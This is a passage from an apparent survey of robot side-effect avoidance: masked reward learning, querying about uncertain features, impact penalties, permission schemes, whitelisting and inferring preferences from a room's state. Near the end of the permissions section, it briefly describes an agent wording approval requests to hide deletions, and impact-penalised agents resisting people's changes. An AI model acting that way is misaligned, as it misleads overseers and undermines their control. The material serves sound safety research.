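Here mⱼ is the mask's entry for feature j, r is the reward, and λ sets how strongly training enforces the mask. The factor (1 − mⱼ) is 0 for relevant features, so the reward can depend on them freely. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1.

Take a reward with two features, the distance from the laptop (x₁) and the distance from the human (x₂):

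r = 2x₁ + 0.6x₂

The instruction mentions only the laptop, so the mask is (1, 0). In a state with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, the reward is 1.6. Adding noise of 0.5 to x₂ raises the reward to 1.9, so the penalty is 0.3. The noise averages 0.5, so the average penalty is also 0.3. If training lowers the weight on x₂ to 0.1, the average penalty falls to 0.05, and at a weight of zero it disappears. Changing the weight on x₁ does not affect the penalty.

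For any linear reward, the average penalty in each state is half the sum of the masked features' absolute weights. This is a lasso penalty, which can push a weight all the way to zero. But if the mask wrongly masks the human's position, and the demonstrations fit much better when the reward depends on it, that feature will keep some of its weight. How much it keeps depends on λ, which the researchers set to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot.

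They tested the method on simulated people who could want, avoid or ignore each of five things: the angle of the mug, and closeness to the table, the laptop, the human and the human's face. This gives 242 possible combinations of preferences, leaving out the one where the person ignores everything. The main measure was how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two paths.

With perfect masks, deleting the masked numbers and penalising their influence both beat a baseline that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's imperfect masks, deletion did poorly, especially when there were many demonstrations, while the penalty kept most of its advantage. To match Masked IRL, deletion needed up to 33% more demonstrations and the baseline up to 4.7 times as many.

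Two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences on the real robot by moving its arm by hand. The researchers measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best available path and the one selected using the learned reward. Compared with the baseline, Masked IRL reduced average regret by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with generated ones, so mistakes in the generated masks removed about a quarter of the improvement. The experts were told which preferences to demonstrate, so ordinary users might be less consistent.

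### Two kinds of mask error

A mask can keep an irrelevant feature or discard a relevant one. Precision is the share of kept features that are relevant, so keeping irrelevant ones lowers it. Recall is the share of relevant features that the mask keeps, so any recall below 1 means false indifference to at least one of them.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues measured both for clear instructions and for ambiguous ones such as "Stay away" or "Table". They also tried having GPT-5 clarify the ambiguous instructions first, giving it the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path kept further from the laptop than the shortest path did, "Stay away" probably meant "Stay away from the laptop". This approach draws on earlier work by Peng and others on language-guided abstraction, which uses language to select the parts of a state that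 a task requires. The last two columns below give the results as approximate counts per 100 relevant features.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | Relevant features discarded | Irrelevant features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 9 | 80 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 12 | 37 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0 | 27 |

Clarification more than halved the number of irrelevant features in the mask. Recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882, although the paper's caption reports an improvement on all metrics. The drop is small and could be due to chance. A real drop would also be unsurprising, because the language model may keep several objects in the mask when an instruction is vague, whereas a wrong clarification leads it to remove the right one. On average, 76.4% of the clarifications included the correct instruction.

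The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.670 to 0.783. It gives equal importance to keeping an irrelevant feature and discarding a relevant one. An irrelevant feature left in the mask allows the reward model to learn an accidental pattern, but more varied demonstrations can correct this. If the mask discards a relevant feature, such as the distance between hot coffee and a person, the masking loss works against any demonstration that shows the feature matters. Someone designing a mask for a robot near people should probably accept many irrelevant features to avoid losing a relevant one.

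The perfect recall for clear instructions is encouraging, but the test was easy. It covered six preferences, each about a single object named in the instruction. People giving instructions in a kitchen won't list everything they want the robot to avoid.

The wording of the prompt can also favour one error over the other. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues ask GPT-5.2 which features a typical person would consider necessary for a task, and tell it to mark a feature irrelevant if its importance is unclear. This keeps the robot from asking about every apple and fork on the table, but it also means that when the language model is unsure about a feature, the feature is recorded as one people don't care about. They ask about each feature ten times and take the majority answer. If that answer is "irrelevant", they pull the feature's weight towards zero with a strength that depends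 on the share of "irrelevant" votes, so a feature that narrowly loses the vote still gets more than half of the full pull.

### Learning what to ignore without asking

Some methods try to find the irrelevant features without any statement from the overseer. In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey train a robot to imitate an expert and at the same time learn a mask, a grid of weights that mixes the features before they reach the rule that chooses the robot's actions. Within each row of the grid, giving more weight to one feature leaves less for the others, so training favours the features that best predict what the expert did. The method performed up to 15% better than the next best one in familiar settings, and succeeded about 9% more often after the surroundings changed.

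*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for rewards learned from comparisons. During training, the method repeatedly removes the weakest connections between the features and the reward model, and adds new ones where they seem most likely to reduce the loss. It substantially improved learning in two simulated movement tasks where 90% of the features were random noise, and in a third where 70% were.

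Random noise is easy to rule out because it has nothing to do with which behaviour people prefer. Colour is much harder to rule out if the red box is always the larger one. *TransMASK* (2026) discusses a feature that is a noisy copy of a relevant one, and argues that training will favour the original because it predicts the expert's actions more reliably. If colour matches size perfectly, the two predict equally well, and training can favour either.

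These methods also can't tell whether the expert doesn't care about a feature or just wasn't paying attention to it. If the expert cares about the laptop but didn't think about it while demonstrating, the laptop's position won't help predict their actions, and the mask will tend to drop it. The robot then copies the expert's lapse along with the rest of the demonstration.

### Asking about the uncertain features

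In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the demonstrations to decide which features a robot should ask about. Someone trying to keep a mug away from a laptop will keep the distance fairly consistent from one demonstration to the next. If the distance varies widely, they either didn't care about it or weren't paying attention to it. What counts as wide differs between features, so the robot compares the variation with that of simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursued the feature while others ignored it. A language model first removes the features it classifies as irrelevant. The robot then names the features it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account.

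Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the uncertain feature, their new demonstrations raised the quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it asked for more demonstrations without an explanation, quality fell by 0.018. Much of the difference came from the learning rule, which gave more weight to the named feature because people had presumably attended to it. When the researchers applied that rule to every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Even so, people mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and their handling of the other features became more variable.

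Comparing paths takes less physical effort than moving a robot arm, so in *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot show two paths that differ in the uncertain feature. In simulation, the chosen paths scored 13.0% higher after five questions than with a standard method for selecting comparisons, and up to 30.8% higher. Pulling the weights of irrelevant features towards zero produced only part of this gain. Much of the rest came from discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features. A learner that treats careless demonstrations as accurate can therefore begin with worse estimates than one that starts out uncertain about those features.

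The robot can also tell the person to focus on the uncertain feature. Twelve participants found such questions easier to answer, and the robot learned better rewards from their answers. But an answer about only the distance to the laptop doesn't show how that distance trades off against spilling the coffee. In simulations with one neglected feature, the focused questions improved the results at first, then made them worse as the robot asked more of them. Some participants disliked having to ignore the other features.

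Focused questions won't correct a mistake in the mask either. The learner assumes the answers depend only on the features it asked about, so no answer can reveal that the language model wrongly marked another feature as irrelevant.

Both studies told participants that all four of the task's features mattered, so they tested recovery from inattention but not the detection of indifference. In the comparison study, people could only click "Prefer A" or "Prefer B", leaving someone who didn't care about the laptop no way to express this. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. This would give the robot an explicit statement of indifference instead of a guess based on variation. (Whether the robot may change something is a different question, since people can permit changes they would rather avoid.)

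A yes or no answer about whether a feature matters can be too simple, because its importance may depend on the situation. Distance from a stove might matter only when the stove is hot. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses contextual feature queries to learn how a feature's importance changes. Participants found that features trained on these answers matched their preferences better than a feature without this adjustment. Six of the 12 participants shared a general preference about distance from a human, while the other six described five variations. For the stove, seven shared a preference and five had their own. A mask based on what a typical person wants would therefore have suited only about half of the participants.

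## Asking permission to change things

A robot that has to cross the room today can't first learn how its overseer feels about every carpet, box and vase, so it may have to start out cautious and ask permission. Much of the research on side effects is about this cautious starting point and uses impact penalties, which subtract points for changing the world whether or not anyone minds.

### Penalising every change

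The simplest impact penalty grows with the distance between the state of the world and a baseline, usually the state the world would have reached if the robot had done nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) notes that the penalty probably depends heavily on which variables the designer includes. The penalty can also lead the robot to undo its own work. A robot that has collected its reward for turning off the switch could turn it back on to bring the world closer to the baseline.

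Relative reachability, the subject of *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), charges the robot for closing off possibilities:

penalty = average over all states g of max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

Here n is the number of steps the robot needs to reach state g from where it is now, n′ is the number it would need from the baseline, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. If the robot can no longer reach g, γ^n counts as 0.

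*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which gives the robot a set of extra reward functions and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this produces cautious but effective behaviour even when the extra reward functions are random.

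In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues instead reward an agent for remaining able to do other jobs later, such as putting flowers in the vase. In their small simulated worlds, this agent walked round the vase, while an ordinary agent broke it. But the first version of their agent also took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it, because eaten sushi can't be used in any later task. The researchers stopped this by ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing.

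None of these penalties contains any information about what the overseer minds. Suppose the household robot can push a box back into place but can't clean a carpet or mend a vase. Half of all possible states have a clean carpet and half have an intact vase, so with γ close to 1, relative reachability charges about ½ for dirtying the carpet and about ½ for breaking the vase. Pushing the box costs almost nothing. If P is this charge of ½ multiplied by whatever strength the designer chooses, the four routes score as follows:

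| Route | Score with the penalty | Score with the overseer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 14 − P | −36 |
| Across the carpet | 12 − P | 12 |
| Pushing the box aside | 10 | 5 |
| The long way round | 6 | 6 |

The robot breaks the vase if P is below 4 and pushes the box if P is above 4. No value of P makes it cross the carpet, the overseer's favourite route. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the strength of such penalties during use, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This removes some of the guesswork from choosing a strength, but adjusting P still can't make this robot choose the carpet.

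The penalties can also discourage changes that people would welcome. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so a robot that cleared a blocked corridor on its way to the switch could lose points for it.

### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang and colleagues replaced the penalty with a prohibition that the user can lift. Their robot classifies each feature of its surroundings as free, locked or unknown. It may change free features, such as its own position, but must never change locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

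A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The safely-optimal policy is the highest-scoring policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. The robot finds it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under constraints. The program calculates how often the robot should expect to take each action in each state, counting later visits less if the task discounts the future. It maximises the total reward from these visits, which must be consistent with how actions change the state and must not include any state the policy has to avoid.

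In the household robot's formula, an unknown feature has a weight of minus infinity, and permission to change it raises the weight to zero, so no saving in steps can justify breaking the vase. If the only change the overseer permits is a dirty carpet, the robot takes the eight-step route, which none of the impact penalties could make it choose. Without permission, however, it may have only a very long route, or none.

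### Finding the features worth asking about

In the paper's example, a robot starts in the corner of a building and has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move any of three boxes (b1, b2 and b3), or open or close any of three doors (d1, d2 and d3). Door d1 is already open and the others are closed. Four routes matter:

| Route, fastest first | Unknown features it changes |
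|---|---|
| 1. Across the carpet | carpet |
| 2. Through d1, moving b1 | b1, d2 |
| 3. Through d1, moving b2 | b2, d2 |
| 4. Through d1, walking round all the boxes | d2 |

Seven features can be free or locked in 128 combinations, and a user would soon tire of being asked about all seven. An unknown feature is relevant only if some set of permissions would make the robot's best policy change it. The algorithm finds these features by locking the ones it has already found and planning again:

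1. With nothing locked, route 1 is best, so the carpet is relevant.
2. With the carpet locked, route 2 is best, which adds b1 and d2.
3. With the carpet and b1 locked, route 3 is best, which adds b2.
4. With b2 locked as well, route 4 is best, and it adds nothing new.

The algorithm has to account for all 16 combinations of the four relevant features to be sure it has missed nothing, but it can skip checking 11 of them. For example, if only b2 is locked, route 1 must still be best, because it was best with nothing locked and doesn't change b2. Zhang and colleagues prove that this shortcut never misses a relevant feature.

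The robot never asks about box b3 or door d3. The best route still allowed leaves both alone, whatever the user forbids, so an answer couldn't change what the robot does. It also has no reason to ask about d1, since it can walk through without moving the door. The user may care a great deal about what is in b3, but the robot doesn't need to know, because the box stays locked. A relevance mask would have to classify b3 as something the user does or doesn't care about, and could get it wrong.

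### Choosing a question by its worst case

Four features may still be too many to ask about, so Zhang and colleagues also consider a robot that can interrupt the user only once, with a question about at most k features. The user says whether the robot may change each one, and the robot takes its best permitted route. Its regret is how much better it could have done by asking about a different set of k features. The robot doesn't know what the user will allow, so it works out the largest possible regret for each question and asks the one with the smallest, called the minimax-regret question.

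For a question about a set of features Q, the calculation is

maximum regret of Q = the largest value, over routes π that change at most k unknown features, of [value of π − value of the best route that changes only features in both Q and π]

In the worst case, the user permits exactly the changes that route π needs and nothing else. The robot can then use only the permissions it asked for.

Suppose the four routes are worth 12, 9, 8 and 6 points, and the robot already knows a long detour worth 0 that changes nothing. With k = 2, three of the possible questions compare like this:

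| Question about | Worst case: the user allows only | Robot gets | It could have had | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet and d2 | b1 and d2 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| carpet and b1 | b1 and d2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| b1 and d2 | carpet | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The other three pairs have a maximum regret of 9 or 12, so the robot asks about the carpet and d2. Asking about b1 without d2 is a poor choice, because moving the box is useless if the door beyond it has to stay shut.

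The number of possible questions grows quickly, so the algorithm takes two more shortcuts. It begins with one question and adds a feature to its candidates only if the feature appears in a worst-case route. It also skips a new question if that question covers no more of an earlier question's worst-case route than the earlier question did, since the new question can't have a lower maximum regret.

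Zhang and colleagues tested this in 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Stepping on a carpet carried no penalty and stepping elsewhere carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot generally preferred to walk on carpets. It always had one carpet-free path along the edge. They scaled maximum regret so that the best possible question scored 0 and a useless one scored 1. Their algorithm and an exhaustive search both scored 0 in every case, but the exhaustive search became much slower as k grew.

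A greedy method, which builds its question one route at a time, often did as well when k was small. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets, which allows 210 questions. When k approached the number of carpets, every method, including picking at random, found good questions.

The minimax rule needs no estimate of how likely the user is to agree, but it may choose a question based on a very unlikely worst case. The researchers also measured average regret for users who permitted each change with some fixed probability. The choice of question hardly mattered when the user nearly always refused, and the greedy method did about as well as minimax when the user nearly always agreed. Between these extremes, the minimax question led to lower average regret.

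### When the robot has no safe route

The minimax method needs a safe route to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this requirement. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe way to do the job or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user. It starts with an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change and tries to keep the expected number of questions low.

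Suppose both routes to the switch go through the same closed door, after which one moves a red box and the other a blue box. In an example with this structure, Zhang and colleagues set the chance of permission at 50% for the shared feature and 60% for each of the others. A natural strategy is to take the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the change on it that the user will most probably allow, which here means a box. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking about the door first takes only 1.7, because a refusal settles the matter immediately:

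0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

The order changes if permission for the door is 90% likely and permission for each box only 10% likely. The job is then probably impossible, and two refusals about the boxes would prove it. Starting with the boxes takes 2.09 questions on average, compared with 2.71 when starting with the door.

A good question therefore has to help the robot both to prove the job impossible and to prove it possible. The robot can prove the job impossible by finding a locked feature on every route, or possible by finding a free feature in every blocking set, which is a minimal set of changes whose prohibition would close all the routes. In the example, the door is one blocking set and the two boxes together are another. Zhang and colleagues' simpler rule scores each feature by adding the expected share of routes that asking about it would rule out to the expected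 share of blocking sets it would remove. With the original probabilities, the door scores 0.75 and each box 0.5. A slower rule also estimates how likely the job is to be possible, and this is the rule that starts with the boxes when permission for them is unlikely.

The researchers tested both rules on 6 × 6 grids with random walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets, running 200 trials per setting. Both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds to compute each question when there were 14 carpets. The slower rule did slightly better, and it also came closest to the ideal number of questions on a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets. If the robot's probability estimates are wrong, it will ask more questions than necessary, but it still won't change anything without permission.

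### Permitting kinds of change

Giving a robot separate permission for each carpet would be exhausting in a large house. In 2018, Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed whitelisting in *Worrying about the Vase*. The agent watches recordings of acceptable behaviour and lists the kinds of change it sees, such as a clean carpet becoming a dirty one. It then receives a penalty for any change that isn't on the list.

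The agent is never quite certain what it is looking at, so it keeps a set of probabilities for what each object is. If an action shifts 0.9 of the probability from "vase" to "shards", the penalty is proportional to 0.9. Each permission on the list covers a change in one direction only, so permission to mend vases doesn't include permission to break them.

Turner tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The whitelisting agent completed every level without a side effect as long as its simulated sensors were reasonably accurate.

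Whitelisting needs far less feedback than asking about each carpet in the house, because one example can cover them all. But a recording of someone walking across a doormat could then permit the robot to walk across an antique rug, if the robot classes both as carpets. Whitelisting also misses harms that don't change how the robot classifies an object. Turner points out that the agent would receive no penalty for passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, because the drive would still look like a hard drive.

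Turner considered "clinginess" a more basic problem. A whitelisting agent, like one penalised for any distance from the initial state, has a reason to resist other people's changes. It might even put objects where nobody can touch them. In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase*, one reader suggested penalising only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. Turner replied that this would help only partly, because people react to what the agent does, and the agent would still be penalised for their reactions.

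Another commenter doubted that avoiding side effects would matter much for advanced AI, because carrying out an instruction such as "make money" unavoidably has many. The commenter argued that an agent would need a detailed model of the user's values to tell which were acceptable, and with such a model it wouldn't need a separate list of permissions. Turner answered that we may not know whether that model is right, so a limit on impact would still be useful as a backup. Permission works best for jobs like the robot's, where most changes are avoidable.

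### Building permission into skills

In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) attach something like a permission to each skill an agent learns. A skill is a reusable behaviour, such as picking up a tool, that the agent practises before it has a task. Each focused skill has one or more target variables, and the agent is rewarded for controlling those and penalised for changing any others.

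In one simulated world, the agent had to gather resources without trampling delicate plants, but the researchers trained it with a reward that didn't depend on the plants. Agents with skills focused on specific targets spared the plants anyway, while agents with other skills trampled them to collect the reward. In a harder world, where the agent had to fetch treasure from a mud patch without tracking much mud around, even agents with focused skills failed without the penalty.

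An earlier method was designed to separate skills by making their effects on non-target variables as similar as possible. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that a robot arm could meet this goal by knocking over a cup of coffee whichever skill it was using.

Their agents wasted effort by walking back to where they had started after collecting an object, because an agent's own position counted as a variable it wasn't supposed to change. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the robot's position is a free feature from the start, so the robot has no reason to walk back.

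### Choosing how to ask

A robot can ask for permission in words, show a planned action for approval, or start moving and let the overseer intervene. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request. The robot groups similar situations and asks most often about the groups where earlier answers contradicted its expectations. It then chooses a form of feedback by weighing how informative that form has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond.

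Unlike Zhang and colleagues' robot, this one initially assumes that all its actions are harmless. It penalises an action only after feedback, or a prediction based on feedback, marks it as harmful. The choice of default matters most in situations the robot hasn't asked about. If a warehouse contains an unfamiliar kind of container, Zhang and colleagues' robot will leave it alone, while this one may drive through it.

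The form of feedback also affects whether the robot can learn that someone doesn't mind. A person asked to approve an action can say yes, but a person asked which of two actions is safer has to pick one even if both are fine. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot then labels the other action unacceptable, with the full penalty for a severe side effect. This is a worse form of the forced-choice problem from reward learning, because a random pick between two harmless actions leads the robot to prohibit one of them. Corrections have a similar bias, because when the person interrupts and demonstrates a better action, the robot treats every other action in that situation as unacceptable.

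Even so, corrections taught the robot to avoid side effects with less feedback than approvals did, though they required constant supervision. Across four simulated tasks, choosing the form of feedback adaptively did as well as or better than the alternatives. In a city navigation task where the robot couldn't avoid all damage, its average travel cost was 49.2, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew the true penalties. Because the tests used simulated people, the results don't show which form real users answer most reliably.

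### Where permissions go wrong

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the features on the robot's list. The robot treats a listed feature as locked if it doesn't know whether it may change it, but it can change unlisted features because the linear program has no constraints to protect them. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) object that a robot's model may include only what its job requires. A robot built to push boxes may represent the box and the floor plan but have no variable for dirt on the rug. It then can't ask about the rug, and answers to its other questions won't protect the rug.

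One remedy is to change the room. Someone watches the robot work, notices that it is damaging the rug, and covers the rug with a protective sheet. In a survey of 180 people, 74% were willing to do this for a household robot. This is a sensible fix for mild, repeated damage, but someone has to notice the damage first. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty for side effects treats every state as a possible future goal, so nobody has to list the relevant features by hand. It still can't protect a distinction that is missing from the robot's description of the world.

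A second assumption is that the user's answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. If this is wrong, the robot mostly just asks unnecessary questions. For example, if the user treats all boxes alike, it could ask about one and skip the rest. Assuming that permissions can be combined is more dangerous. A user might not mind the kitchen door or the front door being open, but would mind both being open at once because the cat could get out. They could truthfully say yes to each door when asked about it separately. Asking about every combination is impractical, since ten features already have 45 pairs. The robot could instead show the user the complete list of changes on its chosen route before setting off, which adds only one question.

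Permission can also depend on how large a change is and when it happens. Zhang and colleagues discuss boxes that the robot may move only a short distance and doors that it may open if it closes them again. They suggest that the robot assume it must always close a door afterwards, even if the user would sometimes let it leave the door open. This takes a few extra steps but remains safe. It also changes which questions are worth asking. Closing d2 takes only one extra step, so in their experiments the minimax robot asked whether d2 was locked and whether the carpet was. The greedy robot used both of its questions on d2.

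Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's survey gives some idea of how much severity affects people's tolerance. About 88% of respondents would tolerate a self-driving car that bounced through potholes, but only 57% would tolerate one that braked hard at stop signs. For a household robot that sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, the figure was 77%.

An overseer can tolerate a change and still prefer to avoid it, but a scheme with only free and locked features can't represent that preference. Suppose the household robot asks whether it may move the box, and the overseer says yes, assuming it will do so only if necessary. The box becomes free, so the weight on moving it goes from minus infinity to zero. The robot now pushes the box aside and takes 10 steps instead of going the long way round in 14. By the overseer's own weights, the first route is worth 5 points and the second 6, so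 the permission has made the overseer slightly worse off. "Would you mind if I moved the box?" would have been a better question than "May I move the box?", and asking how many extra steps the robot should take to avoid moving it would have been better still.

Finally, all these methods assume that the user answers correctly. Wrongly saying yes is usually worse than wrongly saying no, because the robot may break something rather than just take a longer route or report that it can't do the job. If a user mistakenly permits 5% of the changes they would mind, ten questions about such changes will produce at least one false permission about 40% of the time. The robot is also quite likely to act on it, because it asks only about changes that could give it a better route. How sure the robot should be before treating a feature as free to change depends partly on how heavily it will exploit the permission.

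An agent that benefits from approval also has a reason to word its requests in whatever way is most likely to get it. Turner proposed that an agent asking to extend its whitelist should be indifferent to whether the overseer approves. Zhang and colleagues' robots can't manipulate anyone because they ask fixed questions about named features. But an AI agent that writes its own requests can choose what to mention. It will probably get approval more often by asking "May I tidy up the old configuration files?" than by listing the files it is about to delete.

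## Reading indifference from how people left the world

A robot can sometimes learn what its overseer cares about by looking at the room instead of asking. People have usually lived in a room for some time before a robot arrives, so the room's condition partly reflects what they wanted. Shah and colleagues proposed using this as evidence. If a fragile vase is still intact in a busy room, people have probably been walking round it, which suggests that they don't want to break it. A path worn into the carpet suggests that they don't mind walking on it.

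Much of this evidence comes from signs of human effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, argue that the owner of a spotless room can't be indifferent to dirt, because an indifferent owner would have walked in with dirty shoes at some point. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which nobody would have built without caring about it. Dust, however, settles on a vase without effort, so a dusty vase isn't evidence that its owner wants dust.

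Indifference is harder to read from a room than care is. People may wear out a carpet they care about because it is the only way to the kitchen. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) mentions a room that is messy because its owner, Bob, is too busy to clean it. To interpret the mess, a robot has to consider what else Bob could have done and what he would have had to give up to do it.

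### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), searches for the reward function that best explains the state of the room. It assumes that one person, Alice, acted there for a known number of steps before the robot arrived, and that her reward was a weighted sum of known features. It also needs a model of how the room changes by itself and in response to actions. A robot whose model didn't include dust settling by itself might infer that Alice had put it there on purpose.

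As in Masked IRL, better choices are more likely but not certain. RLSP applies this noisily rational model to each of Alice's actions:

P(action) = e^Q(action) / (sum of e^Q over all available actions)

Here Q is the total reward Alice can expect if she takes that action and goes on choosing in the same way. With only two routes, this is the logistic formula from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose walking through the vase saves Alice two steps, worth one point each, and a broken vase has weight c. She then breaks it with probability σ(2 + c), which is 88% if c = 0 and 12% if c = −4.

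The robot can't see what Alice did, only the result, so it adds up the probabilities of everything she might have done:

P(observed room | weights) = sum of P(past | weights) over all pasts that end in that room

In the two-route example, only one possible past leaves the vase intact. That past has a probability of 12% if Alice doesn't care about the vase and 88% if c = −4. The probabilities that the vase survives three separate crossings would be 0.2% and 68%, so an intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it after more crossings.

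RLSP then adjusts the weights step by step to make the observed room more likely. If actions have predictable effects, the adjustment to each weight is proportional to

average amount of the feature in the pasts that fit the room − amount expected from Alice under the current weights

More probable pasts count for more in the average. When the weight c is 0, the pasts that fit the room contain no broken vases but the model predicts 0.88 on average, so the weight falls. At c = −4 the model still predicts 0.12, so the weight keeps falling, but more slowly. Without a further constraint it would never stop, because no finite penalty makes an intact vase certain. The algorithm therefore also uses a prior, a bell curve of plausible weights centred on zero, which pulls every weight back towards that centre. If the prior has a standard deviation of 3, the weight settles at about −2.8.

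Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for its stated task. A constant sets the balance between the two.

### Testing the inferred reward

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with following the stated reward alone, adding a penalty for any deviation from the room's initial features, and adding the relative reachability penalty for closing off possibilities. They tuned the balance between task and penalty for each method.

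| Test | Stated reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, and the stated reward mentions the train | succeeds | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds |
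| Train needs batteries, but the stated reward mentions only the door | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

These were tiny grid worlds designed to show what the method can and can't do, so the table doesn't indicate how often each method would work in a real home.

In the toy train world, a train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, because this kept the train in place. RLSP inferred that Alice didn't want vases or trains broken, and its robot broke neither.

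The battery world most closely matches the household robot's carpet, because it contains an irreversible change that the overseer doesn't mind. The train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery, and nobody can replace used batteries. The room had two batteries when Alice started. When the robot arrives, one is left and the train is still running. The two penalties discourage the robot from taking the last battery. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, so its robot delivers the battery and otherwise waits at the door.

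RLSP also infers that Alice dislikes having batteries around, because a single snapshot looks almost the same whether she used up a battery to run a train or wanted to get rid of it. The mistake does no harm here, but it might if the robot later came across a drawer of spare batteries.

In the apple world the stated reward is zero, and the robot starts harvesting apples because it finds two in Alice's basket. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

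### Two weights of zero

RLSP gave no weight to any position of the toy train. The train moves round its track whatever Alice does, so its positions in the simulated pasts match the model's predictions, and the adjustment to their weights is zero. Zero is the right weight because the robot should let the train run.

In the last test, the broken vase also got a weight of almost zero, and this time the robot walked through the vase. The vase stood directly in the robot's path but far from Alice's route from her starting corner to the door she wanted. Suppose breaking it would have taken her 12 extra steps. Even if she didn't care about the vase, she would have broken it with probability σ(−12), or about six times in a million, so it would almost certainly have survived whether or not she cared. She never had to decide whether to break it, much like an evaluator who doesn't notice a feature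 of an answer.

In both cases, RLSP left the weight close to its prior value. To tell whether any evidence supports a weight of zero, the robot needs the whole posterior, which gives the probability of each possible weight once the robot has seen the room.

For the train, the answer depends on whether Alice could have done anything about its position. In Shah and colleagues' world she could have stopped it by stepping on it, but this would also have broken it. To keep the two effects apart, imagine that the train has a brake. Alice can leave the train running, or spend one point of effort to stop it either at the station or at the far end of the track. A train standing at the station is worth w points to her, one at the far end is worth −w, and a moving train is worth 0 on average. The noisily rational model then gives

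P(train left running) = 1 / (1 + e^(w − 1) + e^(−w − 1))

This is 58% if w = 0 and 5% if w is 4 or −4. Now suppose the robot starts out thinking that −4, 0 and 4 are equally likely for each weight. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these chances by the probability of what the robot sees, then rescales them to add up to 1:

| What the robot sees | Chance of −4 | Chance of 0 | Chance of 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
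|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 3.3 |
| Intact vase on Alice's route | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | −3.5 | 1.3 |
| Running train with a brake | 7% | 86% | 7% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Intact vase far from Alice's route | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The train and the far-away vase have the same mean, but the robot has good evidence that Alice doesn't mind where the train is and none about the vase. If Alice couldn't affect the train, with a brake or in any other way, its row would be identical to the far-away vase's. Shah and colleagues give a larger example of the same problem. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but RLSP would not infer this because they didn't put it there.

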